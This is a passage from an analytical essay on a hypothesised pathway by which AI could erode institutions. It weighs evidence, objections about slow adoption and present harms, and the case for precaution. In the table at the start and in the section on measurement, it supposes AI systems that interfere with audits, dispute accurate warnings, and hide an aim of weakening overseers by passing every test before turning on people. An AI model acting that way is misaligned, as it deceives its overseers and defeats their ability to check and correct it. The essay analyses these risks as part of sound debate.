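| Economies and states stop needing people | Wages fall behind output, and governments cut services for those who no longer pay much tax | Wages keep up with output as AI takes over more tasks |
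| Failures spread between institutions | Each year, AI outages stop more institutions and take longer to fix | Outages stay contained, and staff can work without AI in surprise drills |
| AI systems weaken the institutions that could stop them | Outside tests, models dispute accurate warnings or interfere with audits | Independent investigators search real-world use thoroughly and find no such behaviour |

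Few of these observations would be decisive. Suppose someone gives a mechanism a 10 per cent chance of being real, and then sees something that is three times as likely if the mechanism is real as if it isn't. The probability should rise to 25 per cent. Several such results in a row, all pointing the same way, would raise or lower the probability a great deal.

Forecasts with dates and numbers help too. In 2025 Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI, about double the 2022 figure. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Cybercrime is only loosely connected to institutional collapse, but the same method would work for court backlogs or hospital outages.

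Better measurement can't fully remove a weakness in the last row of the table. A superintelligence that wanted to weaken its overseers would also want to hide that aim, so a test that finds no sign of it becomes less informative as systems become more capable. People could still test the idea on current models, which leave more traces. But no test could refute in advance the claim that a future system would behave well in every possible test and then turn on people, and the claim should carry less weight for that reason.

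### The pace of organisations

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will change society no faster than people can reorganise their work around it. In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs. They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but an independent study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected.

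Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Since then, models have changed people's opinions more than elite debaters did in experiments. This counts somewhat against the prediction about persuasion, although people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and the experiments didn't ask anyone to act against their interests.

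The argument no longer depends on slow progress in AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. They are less impressed by AI's performance on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. They also point to limits outside the technology. For example, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless people reform drug testing. They criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest opponents for assuming that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles.

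This is probably the best objection to the pathway, because it explains why even a very capable system might not reach the scale that link 3 requires. If a hospital takes three years to approve a new tool, its staff have that long to notice that the tool doesn't work.

But organisations that are slow to adopt technology are also slow to repair damage. The Dutch tax authority took years to stop pursuing innocent parents, and Florida's request for outside oversight of OpenAI was still undecided after two months, during which models kept improving. If AI does harm in ways that don't require an institution's permission, slow institutions suffer more. For example, a regulator can receive 99,000 machine-written comments whether or not it has adopted AI.

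Adoption can also happen well before the dangerous capability arrives. A ministry might spend five years connecting an AI service to its records, and the supplier could then replace the model behind it overnight. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. If this is right, even the sectors where mistakes are most dangerous are adopting AI sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests.

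People also create many of the bottlenecks by insisting on a trial, a signature or a second opinion. They can drop these requirements under pressure from competitors, and a persuasive superintelligence could encourage them to. The protection that slow organisations provide therefore depends on whether people keep the rules that slow them down.

### Attention and present harms

Some critics object more to the time people spend on the pathway than to its content. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged everyone to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, including discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to workers' rights. Thorstad would rather focus on poverty, disease and authoritarianism, according to Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*.

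One version of this objection makes a testable claim, that hearing about distant catastrophes makes people care less about present harm. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter.

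The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

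This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make the public indifferent to present harms. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure how institutions divide their limited attention and money. A parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings a year and gives four to superintelligence has six left for everything else. Thorstad argues that belief in an intelligence explosion helped to shift charitable giving away from global health.

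Advocates have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) find that warnings about extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

The institutional pathway is also closer to present harms than most accounts of AI catastrophe. The people who would notice a misaligned benefits system in 2035 are largely the people who investigate unfair benefits systems now, and they would need the same access to records. Reducing present harms and preventing catastrophe compete more directly over research on superintelligent systems that don't yet exist, because that research does little for someone whose benefits have already stopped.

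### What an uncertain danger justifies

The usual case for precaution is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* applies this principle to the *Nature* editorial, which dismissed talk of existential risk without showing that the risk was small enough to dismiss. People accept the same principle when they insure a house that will probably never burn down. The case for delaying a system that might be dangerous is stronger still because a collapse would be permanent, whereas a government can lift the delay if the fear proves groundless.

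Without limits, the same reasoning leads to absurd results. Bostrom has suggested 10¹⁶ as a cautious estimate of how many people could live in the future. A one-in-a-billion chance of preventing their existence would count as 10 million expected deaths, many times the number malaria causes in a year. Almost any guess about the distant future could outweigh any proven way of saving lives. Such guesses also cancel out, because someone can always imagine that the precaution itself causes the disaster, for example by driving AI research into secret military programmes. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero. Some philosophers still defend a cut-off of this kind, though nobody has found a principled way to choose it.

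The danger of AI catastrophe doesn't obviously belong in this category. Most of the medians in the surveys are 1 per cent or more, and even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is well above Buffon's limit. But these figures are for other outcomes and might be badly wrong. They justify investigating the pathway, but justify costly measures only if there is reason to think the measures would work. A measure's value depends on how much it lowers the probability of a collapse. If a collapse would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, lowering its probability by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $10 billion.

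Some measures would be worth taking even if no one built a superintelligence. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Respondents most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Hospitals that can work on paper, power companies that test updates on a few machines first and auditors who visit real households would all limit that kind of damage. They would also make links 4 and 5 less likely to hold. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, so people who reject the pathway could support the same spending as people who fear it.

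They would still disagree about halting the development of more capable models. If the pathway is real, a halt could be the most effective measure, because it would break link 1. If it isn't, people would give up years of better medicine and cheaper services for little benefit. If MIRI is right, resilience is no substitute for a halt, because paper records would not stop a superintelligence that could kill everyone.

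Governments could narrow this disagreement by deciding in advance which observations would trigger stronger measures. For example, a law could stop hospitals from automating anything further if a surprise drill showed that they couldn't treat patients for a day without AI. Sceptics could vote for such a law because they would expect hospitals to pass the drill.
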